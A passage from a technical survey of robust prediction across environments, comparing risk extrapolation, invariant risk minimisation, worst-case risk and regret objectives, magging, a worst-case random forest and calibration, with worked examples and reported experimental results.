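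Theorem 2 drops linearity but assumes that every possible intervention on the inputs occurs. It also requires a loss whose expected value is lowest only for the true probabilities. Any predictor other than the true mechanism is wrong at some input x, and one of the environments contains only x. The predictor has a higher risk than the mechanism there, and if its risks are all equal, it has a higher risk everywhere. The argument still requires the aim of low risk, because equal risks alone don't rule out a wrong predictor. If y = x + noise, the prediction x + 1 is off by the same amount in every environment, so its risks are equal too. Since the theorem needs infinitely many environments, the paper offers it only as insight into how equal risks relate to causes.

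Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, examined what negative weights achieve without causal assumptions. They point out that the MM-REx objective is a fixed combination of the average loss and the worst loss. They also set up a repeated game in which an opponent reweights the environments in each round and the learner then updates its predictor. The learner's score is its total loss compared with that of the best single predictor in hindsight. If the weights may be negative, playing this game well is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Without further assumptions, no method improves on the guarantee of ERM, or of a noisy variant of it, whether or not the weights may be negative.

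These results do not contradict the two theorems, because the opponent may choose reweightings that no intervention on the inputs would produce. But they suggest that REx's benefit comes from the causal premises and that negative weights contribute little on their own.

### Coloured MNIST and after

The first experiments, from 2020, used Coloured MNIST, where the premises hold. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports these accuracies, in per cent:

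| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Worst-case training | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Same task with grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

V-REx's training accuracy was 16 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was more than 50 points higher. Its lead over IRM is within the variation between runs. Worst-case training failed because colour predicts the label better than shape even in the worse training environment, where colour is wrong 20% of the time and shape 25%. If one compares only these two rules by their error rates, shape has the lower MM-REx loss when λ_min is below −0.5.

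The good test results depended on settings tuned on the test set, which is impossible for an unseen environment. They were also sensitive to when the penalty's weight was increased. A network that trains for long enough memorises nearly all its examples, so its training risk approaches zero in every environment. Both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties then become tiny even under plain ERM, although the network still relies on colour. If the penalty is applied too early, it pushes the network towards a constant prediction, which also has equal risks across environments. On Coloured MNIST, the penalty worked best when its weight was increased after about 100 passes through the data, just as memorisation began.

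The one clear advantage of REx over IRM came in three variants of Coloured MNIST whose training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. V-REx beat IRM in all three. When these differences were strong, IRM beat chance at none of the 340 settings tried in a random search, while V-REx beat chance at 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of them in the three variants. These rates are low, but they fit the theory, because REx penalises any difference in risk between environments, while IRM does not reward even performance when only the inputs shift.

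REx also outperformed IRM and ERM on two simulated robot-control tasks with spurious features and naturally varying noise. The benefit disappeared on DomainBed, a suite of tests that compares methods without tuning on the test environment. V-REx scored 52.1% on DomainBed's version of Coloured MNIST, against 52.0% for ERM. On three collections of ordinary images and drawings, V-REx scored 77.9%, 85.8% and 66.7%, against ERM's 77.4%, 85.7% and 67.5%. These differences are too small to justify choosing V-REx over ERM.

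### When the noise differs

The two-noise example, where y = x + noise in both environments but one has noisier outcomes, breaks the equal-noise premise and nothing else. Write u for (1 − b)², the squared error in the weight b. The two risks are then 1 + 4u and 4 + u, and the V-REx objective is

5 + 5u + (9β/4) · (1 − u)²

For β up to 10/9, the minimum stays at u = 0, where b = 1. For larger β, it moves to u = 1 − 10/(9β), and V-REx no longer selects the predictor that is best in both environments.

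| β | b | R_1 | R_2 | Variance of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10/9 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 or 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.44 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.06 or 1.94 | 4.56 | 4.89 | 0.03 |
| → ∞ | 0 or 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

At β = 10 the risks are 4.56 and 4.89 instead of 1 and 4, and the predictor either ignores x almost completely or nearly doubles it. MM-REx jumps from b = 1 to b = 0 or 2 once λ_min falls below −1/3, as the standard-deviation penalty did. Accepting higher training risk does not lower the risk in any new environment where y = x + noise, whereas it could in the model with s = 1 and s = 3. IRMv1 keeps b = 1 for every penalty weight because its gradient there is zero in both environments, however noisy they are.

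When a spurious feature is available, unequal noise does worse damage. In the original linear example, equal risk selects the rule that uses only the spurious feature x3. The formula for the risk of b1·x1 + b3·x3 shows why:

σ² · [ (1 − b1 − b3)² + (1 − b3)² ] + b3²

The changing variance σ² drops out only if the square bracket is zero, which requires b3 = 1 and b1 = 0. The causal diagram is the same as in the model of Wang and colleagues, where equal risks select the cause. The models differ only in whether the noise in y or the noise in x3 changes between environments, and someone who has only the risks cannot tell which one changed.

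The appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains this analysis, along with simulations that support it. The simulations measure the squared error in the weights that each method learns, averaged over seven runs. When the noise in the effects of y varied between environments, the error in the weights on those effects was 0.008 for REx and 0.001 for IRM. When the noise in y itself varied, the same error was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. These figures are for the version with no hidden variables and unmixed inputs. The paper acknowledges that REx performs poorly in this setting, but argues that the equal-noise assumption is not overly restrictive because it only forbids interventions on y. However, the worn blood-pressure cuff from the earlier example would count as a forbidden intervention, and worn cuffs are not unusual.

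One possible fix is to subtract a baseline from each risk before comparing them. The paper reports that subtracting the variance of y in each environment did not solve the problem and made results worse where the noise was already equal. The two-noise example suggests why. The variance of y is 5 in both environments, so subtracting it leaves the difference between the risks unchanged. The baselines that would work are 1 and 4, the lowest risks any b can reach in the two environments. Subtracting those turns risk into regret, and Freni and colleagues note that an objective based on regret does not depend on the noise variance.

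### Later uses of equal risk

Several later methods build on REx but equalise risks differently. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) treats training and future environments as random draws from one population. Its method minimises the level that the risk stays below with probability α. Setting α = 0.5 targets a typical environment, and α = 1 targets the worst. When there are only a handful of training environments, the method fits a smooth curve to their risks, with a tail that extends past the largest observed risk. As α approaches 1, this tail dominates the objective, which drives the risks together. Under further conditions, the result is the causal predictor. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) rewrites V-REx in similar terms, as the expected risk plus a multiple of its variance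 over a distribution of environments.

A probability is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but using one does not remove the problem with noise. If the curve is a normal distribution, the objective is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, as in the method of Xie and colleagues. In the two-noise example, training then moves away from b = 1 once α exceeds about 0.95.

The most developed theory comes from Wang and colleagues. Their method, negative weight distributionally robust optimisation (NegDRO), is aimed more at finding causes than at prediction. It uses the MM-REx objective for linear models, with λ_min = −γ. They add an account of when the method works and how to compute it.

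They assume additive interventions, in which each environment adds its own random disturbance to the inputs and none to the outcome. The risk of a linear rule then has three parts: the noise variance of y, a term proportional to the error in the weights, and a term quadratic in that error. The first two are the same in every environment, while the third grows with the strength of the disturbances. If one environment has stronger disturbances than another in every direction, their risks can be equal only when the error is zero. Two environments can therefore be enough, however many inputs there are, instead of three interventions per input. Equal risks also imply zero error if the disturbances in one group of environments are, on a weighted average, stronger in every direction than those in another group.

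Making risks equal can fail in ordinary designs. Suppose there are three inputs, and each of three environments disturbs a different one with the same strength. A wrong rule that is equally sensitive to all three disturbances then has the same risk in every environment, so the risks alone cannot distinguish it from the causal rule.

Negative weights make the objective non-convex, so gradient descent could get stuck far from the best solution. But Wang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, any point where the gradient vanishes lies close to the causal weights if γ is large and a smoothing term is small enough. This is consistent with the hardness result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the causal conditions make the problem tractable. The method is also faster in practice than older methods, which test every subset of the inputs. Two of them took more than half an hour with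 25 inputs.

NegDRO also allows hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome, which the REx theorems exclude. But it keeps the equal-noise premise that the causal rule's error has the same mean square in every environment, and makes this premise part of its "invariance principle".

Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, regard NegDRO's other assumptions as the limiting ones. NegDRO requires additive interventions and a linear causal model of the whole system, including the relations among the inputs. It also requires environments that differ enough. They warn that if the environments are too similar, methods of this type may select inputs that are not causes and are not guaranteed to find even some of the true causes.

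Their alternative drops the restriction on interventions and requires a set of inputs to have the same best linear weights and the same resulting risk in every environment. One of their examples shows why equal weights are not enough. In it, y is the sum of a cause with variance 1 and noise with variance 1, and an effect equals a·y plus noise. In one environment a is 1 and the effect's noise variance is 2, while in the other a is 1/2 and the noise variance is 3/2. The best weight for predicting y from the effect alone is 1/2 in both environments, so a rule that uses only the effect satisfies the IRM constraint. But its risks are 1 and 1.5, so it fails the equal-risk requirement.

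So equal risk carries information that the IRM constraint misses, provided that the noise is equal. Zhang and colleagues still assume that the noise in the outcome has the same distribution in every environment. If one clinic measures blood pressure with a worn cuff and another with a new one, the noise differs and the true causes fail their test.

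## Minimising the worst risk or the worst regret

Training can protect the worst-off environment without making the risks equal. Worst-case training minimises the largest risk among the training environments, so making a better environment worse does not help. Noise can still distort the result, because the environment with the largest risk may simply be the one with the worst instruments. Under squared error, this problem can be avoided by minimising the largest regret, which is the gap between an environment's risk and the lowest risk it could have. But this requires an estimate of that lowest risk for each environment, and it can leave a noisy environment with a somewhat higher risk than necessary.

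### What worst-case training guarantees

Worst-case training is usually called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) in papers on neural networks, and Freni and colleagues call it maximum risk minimisation.

The guarantee covers mixtures of the training environments. Suppose 30% of a new hospital's patients resemble those of hospital A and 70% resemble those of hospital B. Any predictor's risk there is 0.3 · R_A + 0.7 · R_B, which cannot exceed the larger of the two risks, and the same holds for any other proportions. The largest risk over all mixtures therefore equals the largest risk over the training environments, so minimising the second also minimises the first. ERM is optimal only for the mixture in the training data.

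This argument covers only mixtures of the training environments. In Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time in every such mixture, but only 10% of the time in the test environment, where worst-case training did badly. Using regret instead of risk would not have helped, because following the colour gives the lowest possible error rate in both training environments and so has zero regret in both.

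Once a large neural network has memorised its training examples, its training loss is close to zero in every environment. This weakens the V-REx penalty and, as Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, makes plain group DRO fail. The network does badly on some groups because it generalises badly to them, and the training losses don't reflect this. Sagawa and Hashimoto therefore combined group DRO with either a stronger penalty on large weights or early stopping. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

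### Risk, negative reward and regret

Freni and colleagues consider three quantities whose maximum training can minimise:

squared error: R_e(f) = E_e[ (Y − f(X))² ]

negative reward: R_e(f) − E_e[ Y² ]

regret: R_e(f) − the minimum of R_e(g) over all g in F

F is the class of predictors that training can choose from. E_e[Y²] is the risk of always predicting zero, so the negative reward is below zero when f has lower risk than that. Regret is how much more risk f has in environment e than the best predictor for e alone.

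The negative reward comes from *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2014). Regret is an older idea from statistical decision theory. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) made it a training objective for cases where the test distribution is a reweighting of a single training distribution. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to data from several known environments.

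The negative reward and the regret both subtract from the risk a number that depends on the environment but not on f. All three quantities therefore rank predictors in the same order within one environment, and they differ only in which environment is worst. For the same reason, as Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) note in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, subtracting the lowest achievable risks does not change which predictors are Pareto efficient. It only changes which efficient predictor minimises the maximum. Relative improvement and bargaining use other baselines.

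### Why noise drops out of regret

Recall that under squared error the risk is

R_e(f) = σ_e² + E_e[ (f_e(X) − f(X))² ]

The lowest achievable risk contains the same noise variance:

min R_e(g) = σ_e² + min E_e[ (f_e(X) − g(X))² ]

with both minima over g in F. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels σ_e². If F contains the true function f_e, the remaining minimum is zero, because g can be f_e itself. This leaves

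regret of f in e = E_e[ (f_e(X) − f(X))² ]

Freni and colleagues conclude that minimising the largest regret gives the same predictor however noisy the environments are. It is the predictor worst-case training would choose if the outcomes had no noise. The negative reward does not depend on the noise either, since σ_e² appears in both the risk and E_e[Y²] and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

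If F contains the true functions, minimising the worst risk and minimising the worst regret can give different predictors only when environments differ in both their noise levels and their true functions. If the noise is equal, the largest risk and the largest regret differ by a constant, so the same predictor minimises both. If all environments share one true function, that function has the lowest risk in each of them, whatever the noise, so it minimises both. This is why b = 1 minimised the worst risk in the earlier example with two noise levels.

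Agarwal and Zhang give a small case where minimising the worst risk and minimising the worst regret select different estimates. One distribution always produces 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. Training may estimate the mean as 0.3 or 0.6. The estimate 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 in the first distribution and 0.29 in the second, and the estimate 0.6 has risks of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst risk selects 0.6, because 0.26 is less than 0.29. Compared with 0.3, this lowers the risk by 0.03 in the noisy distribution and raises it by 0.21 in the other. Minimising the worst regret selects 0.3.

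### How far the guarantees reach

Theorem 3 of Freni and colleagues extends the guarantee for mixtures to all three quantities. The argument about the two hospitals applies directly to squared error and negative reward, but regret requires one more step. Because a single predictor must be used for the whole mixture, the lowest risk in the mixture is at least the weighted mean of the lowest risks in the separate environments. The regret in the mixture is therefore at most the weighted mean of the separate regrets, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

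Their Proposition 6 also covers some environments that are not mixtures. Suppose that y rises with x at a slope of 1 in one training environment, 3 in the other and 2 in a new environment. The new environment is not a half-and-half mixture of the other two, because every case in it follows slope 2, whereas in the mixture half would follow slope 1 and half slope 3. The proposition applies to every environment whose function f_e is a weighted average of the training functions, provided that the inputs have the same distribution everywhere. The largest negative reward over these environments then equals the largest over the training environments, and the same is true of regret if F contains all the weighted averages.

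For squared error, the proposition also requires the noise variance to be the same in every environment. Otherwise, a new environment with slope 3 could be noisier than any training environment, and its risk could exceed all the training risks. No version of the proposition covers a slope of 5. The condition on the inputs is also strict, since it excludes hospitals that differ in the age of their patients.

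Mo and colleagues assume that the training environments are random draws from a larger population. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, they bound how far the largest regret in the whole population can exceed the lowest achievable value. One part of the bound shrinks as the smallest training environment grows. The other shrinks as the number of training environments K grows, roughly as K^(−1/α), where α is larger if environments close to the worst one are rarer. If bad environments are very rare, the bound is therefore useful only with a great many training environments.

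### Two slopes and two noise levels

A small example shows how differently the objectives behave. The input x has mean zero and variance 1 in both environments.

environment 1: y = x + noise with variance 1

environment 2: y = 3x + noise with variance 9

The predictor is f(x) = bx, so the risks are

R_1 = (b − 1)² + 1

R_2 = (b − 3)² + 9

and the regrets are (b − 1)² and (b − 3)².

| Objective | b | R_1 | R_2 | Regret in 1 | Regret in 2 |
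|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 9 |
| Smallest worst negative reward | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| ERM, with 80% of the data from environment 1 | 1.4 | 1.16 | 11.56 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Smallest worst regret | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest worst risk | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Equal risk | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Every b from 1 to 3 is Pareto efficient, because moving b within this range lowers one risk and raises the other. IRM and equal risk both give values of b outside this range. Equal risk, which V-REx approaches as its penalty grows, gives risks of 10 and 10, while b = 3 gives 5 and 9.

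IRM requires invariance even when this lowers accuracy. Here the best slope differs between the environments, so no rule that uses x satisfies the constraint, and only b = 0 is left. The constraint requires the shared classifier to do at least as well in each environment as any other classifier on the same representation, and once the representation omits x, no other classifier can do better. Regret is measured against rules that may use x, so b = 0 has a regret of 1 in one environment and 9 in the other. The example therefore does not fit a reading of IRM that Agarwal and Zhang mention, in which it minimises the average risk subject to a limit on the regret in every environment.

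ERM gives more weight to the environment with more data. With equal amounts of data it would give b = 2, as minimising the worst regret does, but only because there are two environments and x has the same variance in both. Adding a third environment with slope 1 would move the ERM solution to 5/3 and leave the regret solution at 2.

Here, the less noisy environment has no influence on the worst-case solution. According to Mo and colleagues, the solution is one environment's own best rule if the noise variance there is at least as large as that rule's risk in every other environment. Environment 2 meets this condition because its noise variance is 9 and its best rule, b = 3, has a risk of 4 + 1 = 5 in environment 1. If the noise variance in environment 2 were s instead of 9, the solution would be b = (7 + s)/4 up to s = 5 and b = 3 for larger s. With equal noise, at s = 1, it would be b =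 2. A clinic could therefore pull the shared rule towards its own patients by keeping worse records, which would make its data noisier.

Worst-case training, which gives b = 3, does worse in environment 1 than always predicting zero, with a risk of 5 compared with 2. Minimising the worst-case negative reward avoids this. At b = 1, the shared rule improves on predicting zero by 1 in environment 1 and by 5 in environment 2, and no other b has a larger minimum improvement. The drawback is a risk of 13 in environment 2.

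Minimising the worst regret picks the slope midway between the environments' best slopes, regardless of the noise. Each environment's risk is then 1 higher than under its own best rule. Mo and colleagues show that, if the inputs have the same covariance in every environment, at least two environments tie for the largest regret at the solution, unless all of them share the same best rule. A single environment therefore never determines the result. The researchers describe the method as aiming for equal regret, which makes it a criterion of fairness as well as robustness.

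### Maximin effects and magging

With several inputs, each environment's best linear rule is a point whose coordinates are the weights on the inputs. The weighted averages of these points fill a region. If the inputs have the same covariance in every environment, the rule with the smallest worst negative reward, called the maximin effect, is the point of this region closest to zero. The rule with the smallest worst regret is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the points. In both cases, the covariance of the inputs determines how distance is measured.

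*Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) interprets the maximin effect as the part of the relation that all groups have in common. This is useful to a scientist looking for effects that hold everywhere, but the maximin effect can be a very cautious predictor. Mo and colleagues point out that if the inputs are uncorrelated with the outcome in even one environment, the maximin rule predicts zero for everyone.

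The maximin solution also depends on the choice of zero point. In the two-slope example, suppose the task is to predict y − 2x instead of y. The slopes become −1 and 1, and the maximin solution is zero. Adding 2x back gives b = 2, whereas applying the same method to y gave b = 1. Minimising the worst regret gives b = 2 either way. This dependence on the zero point may not matter to someone with a good reason to treat zero as the default, but in many prediction problems the zero point is arbitrary.

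*Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014) turns the idea into a simple procedure called maximin aggregation. It fits a predictor separately in each environment, which several computers can do in parallel, then takes the weighted average of these predictors that maximises the smallest explained variance across environments. In the paper's illustration, the fit to the pooled data misses the signal that the environments share, while the magging estimate follows it closely.

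Magging relies on the inputs having the same distribution in every environment. Freni and colleagues construct a case where this fails. Three environments have slopes of 3, −3 and 2, with noise variance 1. In the first and third, 90% of the x values are positive, and in the second 90% are negative. An average of straight lines is a straight line, and the best straight line predicts zero everywhere and has a worst risk of 49. A V-shaped rule, with slope 2.4 for positive x and −2.4 for negative x, has a worst risk of 18.28, because the sign of x strongly suggests which environment a case comes from.

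### A random forest for the worst environment

Freni and colleagues built a random forest method that does not have this limitation. A random forest averages many regression trees, each of which divides the inputs into regions called leaves and predicts one value per leaf, normally the average outcome there. Their method grows the trees as usual, then recalculates each tree's leaf values to minimise the largest risk across the environments. It has to optimise all the values in a tree together, because changing one can change which environment has the largest risk. This problem is convex, so standard solvers can handle it. The user can choose squared error, negative reward or regret as the risk.

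In the first simulation by Freni and colleagues, three environments differ in their inputs and in the function f_e. They measured how far each method's predictions were from the function that truly minimises the largest squared error. The mean squared distance was 2.25 for their forest, 4.48 for magging, 6.97 for a plain forest and 11.88 for group DRO with a neural network. The plain forest is at a disadvantage on this measure because it aims at a different function. Group DRO aims at the same function and still came last, probably more because of the neural network than because of the objective.

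In a second simulation, the modified forest reduced the largest risk by a third, from the plain forest's 24.88 to 16.75, but raised the average risk by 6.5%, from 12.82 to 13.65. Its largest risk was close to the best possible value of 16.58. Choosing the splits as well as the leaf values for the worst environment lowered the largest risk only to 16.54, and took about 39 seconds instead of one.

When all the environments were identical, the modified forest did as well as the plain one. Magging did worse, because each of its forests learned from only a fifth of the data. The modified forest also loses its advantage when the leaves are very small. With one example per leaf, the ordinary value already fits that example perfectly, so there is nothing left to adjust. Sagawa and Hashimoto's networks had the same problem.

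The simulations of cost and of identical environments support worst-case training where environments need different rules. But because they used the same noise variance in every environment, they cannot show whether it is better to minimise the worst risk or the worst regret.

For real data, Freni and colleagues used house values from the 1990 US census in the 25 largest counties of California. They treated each county as an environment, trained on twenty and tested on the other five, and repeated this for five groups of neighbouring counties. The table gives the largest squared error among the five test counties.

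| Test group | Plain forest | Forest for worst risk | Forest for worst negative reward | Forest for worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 2.295 | 1.452 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.485 | 0.403 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 1.683 | 0.946 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.004 | 0.839 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 1.063 | 0.546 |

The forest for worst risk performed better than the plain forest in four of the five groups, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. It also performed better in 126 of 200 random choices of five test counties. Neural group DRO performed worse than the plain forest in all five groups. The forest for worst negative reward predicted values closer to zero and was usually far worse.

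Minimising regret does not look good here either. It gives the lowest error in group II but a higher error than the plain forest in the other four groups. However, the table compares methods by their largest raw error, which the forest for worst risk is trained to minimise. Freni and colleagues do not report regret in the test counties or the average error, so the housing data do not show how the gains affected either. They also found that errors within a county were fairly similar from one county to the next. If the noise was similar too, minimising regret could have corrected little.

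### Unequal noise in low-rank approximation

Research on a related problem gives better evidence on noise. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many measured variables with a few combinations of them, chosen to reconstruct the originals with the smallest squared error. In *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) study how to choose one set of combinations for several environments.

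The algebra is the same as in prediction. Suppose there are p variables and k combinations of them, and environment e adds independent noise of variance σ_e² to every variable. The noise then adds (p − k) · σ_e² to the reconstruction error in that environment, whichever combinations one chooses. It adds the same amount to the lowest possible error, so it cancels out of the regret.

Fries and colleagues tested this with five simulated environments, 20 variables and a different level of random noise in each environment. They trained both methods on noisy data and measured the largest reconstruction error on noise-free data. Minimising the worst regret worked about as well as it had with noise-free training data. Minimising the worst reconstruction error gave a worse result than it had with noise-free training data, even though the test measured reconstruction error. With ten combinations, enough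 to capture the noise-free data fully, the two methods gave almost identical results when trained without noise. With five, their results differed even without noise, but adding noise worsened only the results from minimising the worst reconstruction error.

Testing on noise-free data is the right choice if the noise comes from faulty instruments and the user cares about the quantity being measured. If the noise is part of the outcome that people actually experience, the case for minimising regret is weaker.

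Fries and colleagues also used measurements from FLUXNET, a worldwide network of towers that record the exchange of carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy between ecosystems and the air. They divided the world into climate regions and made 20 random splits into five training regions and eight test regions. Total variance differs a lot between regions, so they minimised the worst regret as a share of each region's total variance. Compared with PCA on the pooled data, this raised the variance explained in the worst training region by a median of 25.6% and in the worst test region by a median of 16.6%. It lowered average performance in the training regions by a median of 7.5%, close to the drop in the forest simulation.

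The method improved performance on the worst test region in 16 of the 20 splits. Part of the gain may come simply from giving every region equal weight, because doing so in ordinary PCA also helped, though typically less.

### Objections to regret

Minimising regret can leave a noisy environment with a high absolute error. In the two-slope example, going from b = 3 to b = 2 lowers the risk in the better-off environment from 5 to 2 but raises it in the worse-off one from 9 to 10, a change that a follower of Rawls would reject.

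But minimising the worst regret instead of the worst risk raises the largest risk by at most r, the smallest achievable worst regret. At the regret solution, the risk in each environment is at most r above the lowest risk possible there, and no rule can have a worst risk below the lowest risk possible in the noisiest environment. In the example, r is 1. If the noise variance in environment 2 were 100, minimising regret would leave a risk of 101 there, and minimising the worst risk could lower it only to 100. Most of the high error in a noisy environment is there whatever the training objective. The bound is small only if some shared rule comes close to the lowest possible risk in every environment.

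A more awkward objection is that regret depends on predictors that nobody would use. Agarwal and Zhang describe three predictors with the following risks, where ε is a tiny positive number:

| Predictor | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 |

C looks like the sensible choice, and worst-case training selects it, but minimising the worst regret selects B. Because A has zero risk in environment 1, C has a regret of 0.5 + ε there, just above B's largest regret of 0.5. Without A, C's largest regret falls to ε, well below B's, and minimising the worst regret selects C. Including A therefore changes the choice between B and C, even though neither method would select A itself. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice if the best predictors for different environments vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

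Regret is also harder to measure than risk, because training has to estimate the lowest achievable risk in each environment, and with little data the estimate is too low. A linear rule with p weights, fitted to n examples, leaves an average squared residual of about σ² · (1 − p/n), where σ² is the noise variance. With 20 weights and 100 patients, this is 80% of σ², so subtracting it leaves 20% of the noise that regret should remove. The estimated regret then includes 1.8 of noise in an environment where σ² is 9, compared with 0.2 where it is 1. The forest of Freni and colleagues has the same weakness, because it subtracts the training error of a separate tree for each environment. This may have contributed to its poor results on the housing data, although they did not test this.

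The smallest environment also limits the accuracy that Mo and colleagues can guarantee. Agarwal and Zhang instead assume that all the data come from one training distribution, and in that setting regret can be easier to learn than risk. For squared error and a convex class of predictors, the estimation error in the worst regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the error in the worst risk cannot shrink faster than 1/√n.

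Data without outcomes can also help. Once we have an estimate of f_e, we can estimate E_e[(f_e(X) − f(X))²] from inputs alone. Wegel and colleagues use this for squared error and related losses. They fit a model in each environment, use it to label further inputs, and train the shared predictor on the resulting data. The number of real labels required then depends on how hard each environment is to learn by itself, even if the shared predictor has to be much more complex. They prove that this reduction in labels is not possible in general for plain error rates, even if the best classifier in every environment is already known.

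## Calibration in every environment and its price

Equal risk, worst risk and regret all concern the size of a predictor's errors, while calibration requires that a score of s go with an average outcome of s in every environment. IRM trains for this property, because its constraint amounts to group sufficiency. Calibration in every environment does not reduce accuracy if one rule is best everywhere, but it can reduce accuracy substantially if the environments need different rules. IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, can also return scores that are not calibrated even in the training environments.

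### From one optimal classifier to calibrated scores

Take a fixed representation Φ and a single environment e. Under squared error, the risk of a classifier w on top of Φ splits into two parts:

R_e(w∘Φ) = E_e[ Var_e(y | Φ) ] + E_e[ (E_e[y | Φ] − w(Φ))² ]

The first part is the spread of outcomes among examples with the same features, which w cannot change. The second part is zero only if w(z) equals E_e[y | Φ = z] for every feature value z that occurs in e. The best classifier in an environment therefore predicts that environment's average outcome for each feature value.

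IRM requires the same w to be best in every training environment. If z occurs in two of them, w(z) must equal both averages, so the averages must be equal. Conversely, if the averages agree wherever two environments share a feature value, w can take the common value there and be best in both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves this equivalence for squared error and for the logistic loss, which is commonly used in classification.

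Several feature values may receive the same score s. Each of them has an average outcome of s in every environment where it occurs, so the examples with score s also have an average outcome of s, whatever the mix of feature values. The score is therefore calibrated in every training environment, and hence sufficient. Conversely, any score that is calibrated in every environment satisfies the IRM constraint, with the score itself as the representation and the identity function as w.

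In Coloured MNIST, the best probability to predict from shape is 75% in both training environments, but the best to predict from colour is 80% in one and 90% in the other. This argument depends on the loss. If the risk were the error rate, a classifier would only have to pick the more likely label, so following the colour would be optimal in both environments. The constraint would then allow scores that correspond to different probabilities in different environments.

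### When calibration costs accuracy

Li and Zhang write that multi-calibration "does not have a fairness-accuracy trade-off" and give this as a reason for its wide use. The claim is correct for the groups in the original definition, which depend only on the inputs. Suppose women over 60 with score s make up a share q of all cases and have an average outcome of s + δ. Adding δ to their scores corrects the calibration and lowers the average squared error by q·δ². The most accurate predictor, E[y | x], is calibrated in every group of this kind.

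A predictor can be calibrated in every environment and still be inaccurate. In an example from Li and Zhang, y = x1 + x2 + noise in every environment, where x1, x2 and the noise are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The predictors 0, x1 and x1 + x2 are all calibrated, but their risks are 3, 2 and 1. IRM selects among them by minimising the error. An older method, invariant causal prediction, keeps only the inputs common to all the invariant sets. Since the empty set is one of these, the method keeps no inputs and predicts 0.

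A trade-off appears when the environments need different rules and the inputs don't reveal the environment. Let x2 raise the outcome in one environment and lower it in the other:

environment 1: y = x1 + x2 + noise

environment 2: y = x1 − x2 + noise

Suppose that 80% of the data come from environment 1.

| Prediction | Calibrated in both | Risk in 1 | Risk in 2 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
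| 0 | yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x1 | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 + 0.6·x2 (ERM) | no | 1.16 | 3.56 | 1.64 |
| x1 + x2 in 1, x1 − x2 in 2 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any predictor f that is calibrated in both environments has a risk of at least 2. Calibration implies that the average of y·f equals the average of f² in each environment. Averaging the two equations cancels x2 and leaves E[x1·f] = E[f²]. Since x1 has variance 1, E[x1·f] is at most the square root of E[f²], so E[f²] is at most 1. The risk of f is E[y²] − E[f²], which is therefore at least 3 − 1 = 2.

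Calibration therefore raises the average risk from 1.64 to 2. The risk rises in the larger environment and falls from 3.56 to 2 in the smaller one. When the ERM predictor outputs 1, the average outcome is 1.18 in environment 1 and 0.29 in environment 2. Worst-case training also selects x1 in this example, so requiring calibration adds no risk for someone who cares only about the worse environment.

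Using the environment as an input would lower both risks to 1 and keep the scores calibrated. This may be illegal if the environments are demographic groups. It also does not help in a new environment, where nobody knows yet which sign applies.

### FAIRM

Li and Zhang designed a method, FAIRM (filtration-assisted invariant risk minimisation), to give both calibration and a low worst risk in unseen environments. It accepts a representation Φ only if two conditions hold for every pair of training environments e and e′ and every classifier u in the permitted class:

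E_e[ u(Φ(x)) · y ] = E_e′[ u(Φ(x)) · y ]

E_e[ u(Φ(x))² ] = E_e′[ u(Φ(x))² ]

For linear rules on inputs with mean zero, the first condition means that each chosen input has the same covariance with y in every environment. The second means that the variances of the chosen inputs and their covariances with one another are the same in every environment.

Neither condition involves the final classifier, so FAIRM can first find the representations that meet both, and then choose the one that, with its classifier, has the lowest average risk. Checking every subset of p inputs would take 2^p tests. The linear version instead drops each input whose covariance with y varies across environments. For each remaining input, it then forms a candidate set from the remaining inputs whose covariance with that input is stable, which gives at most p sets. It fits a regression on each set and keeps the one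 with the lowest error on held-out data.

The effect of the two conditions is visible when the squared-error risk is multiplied out:

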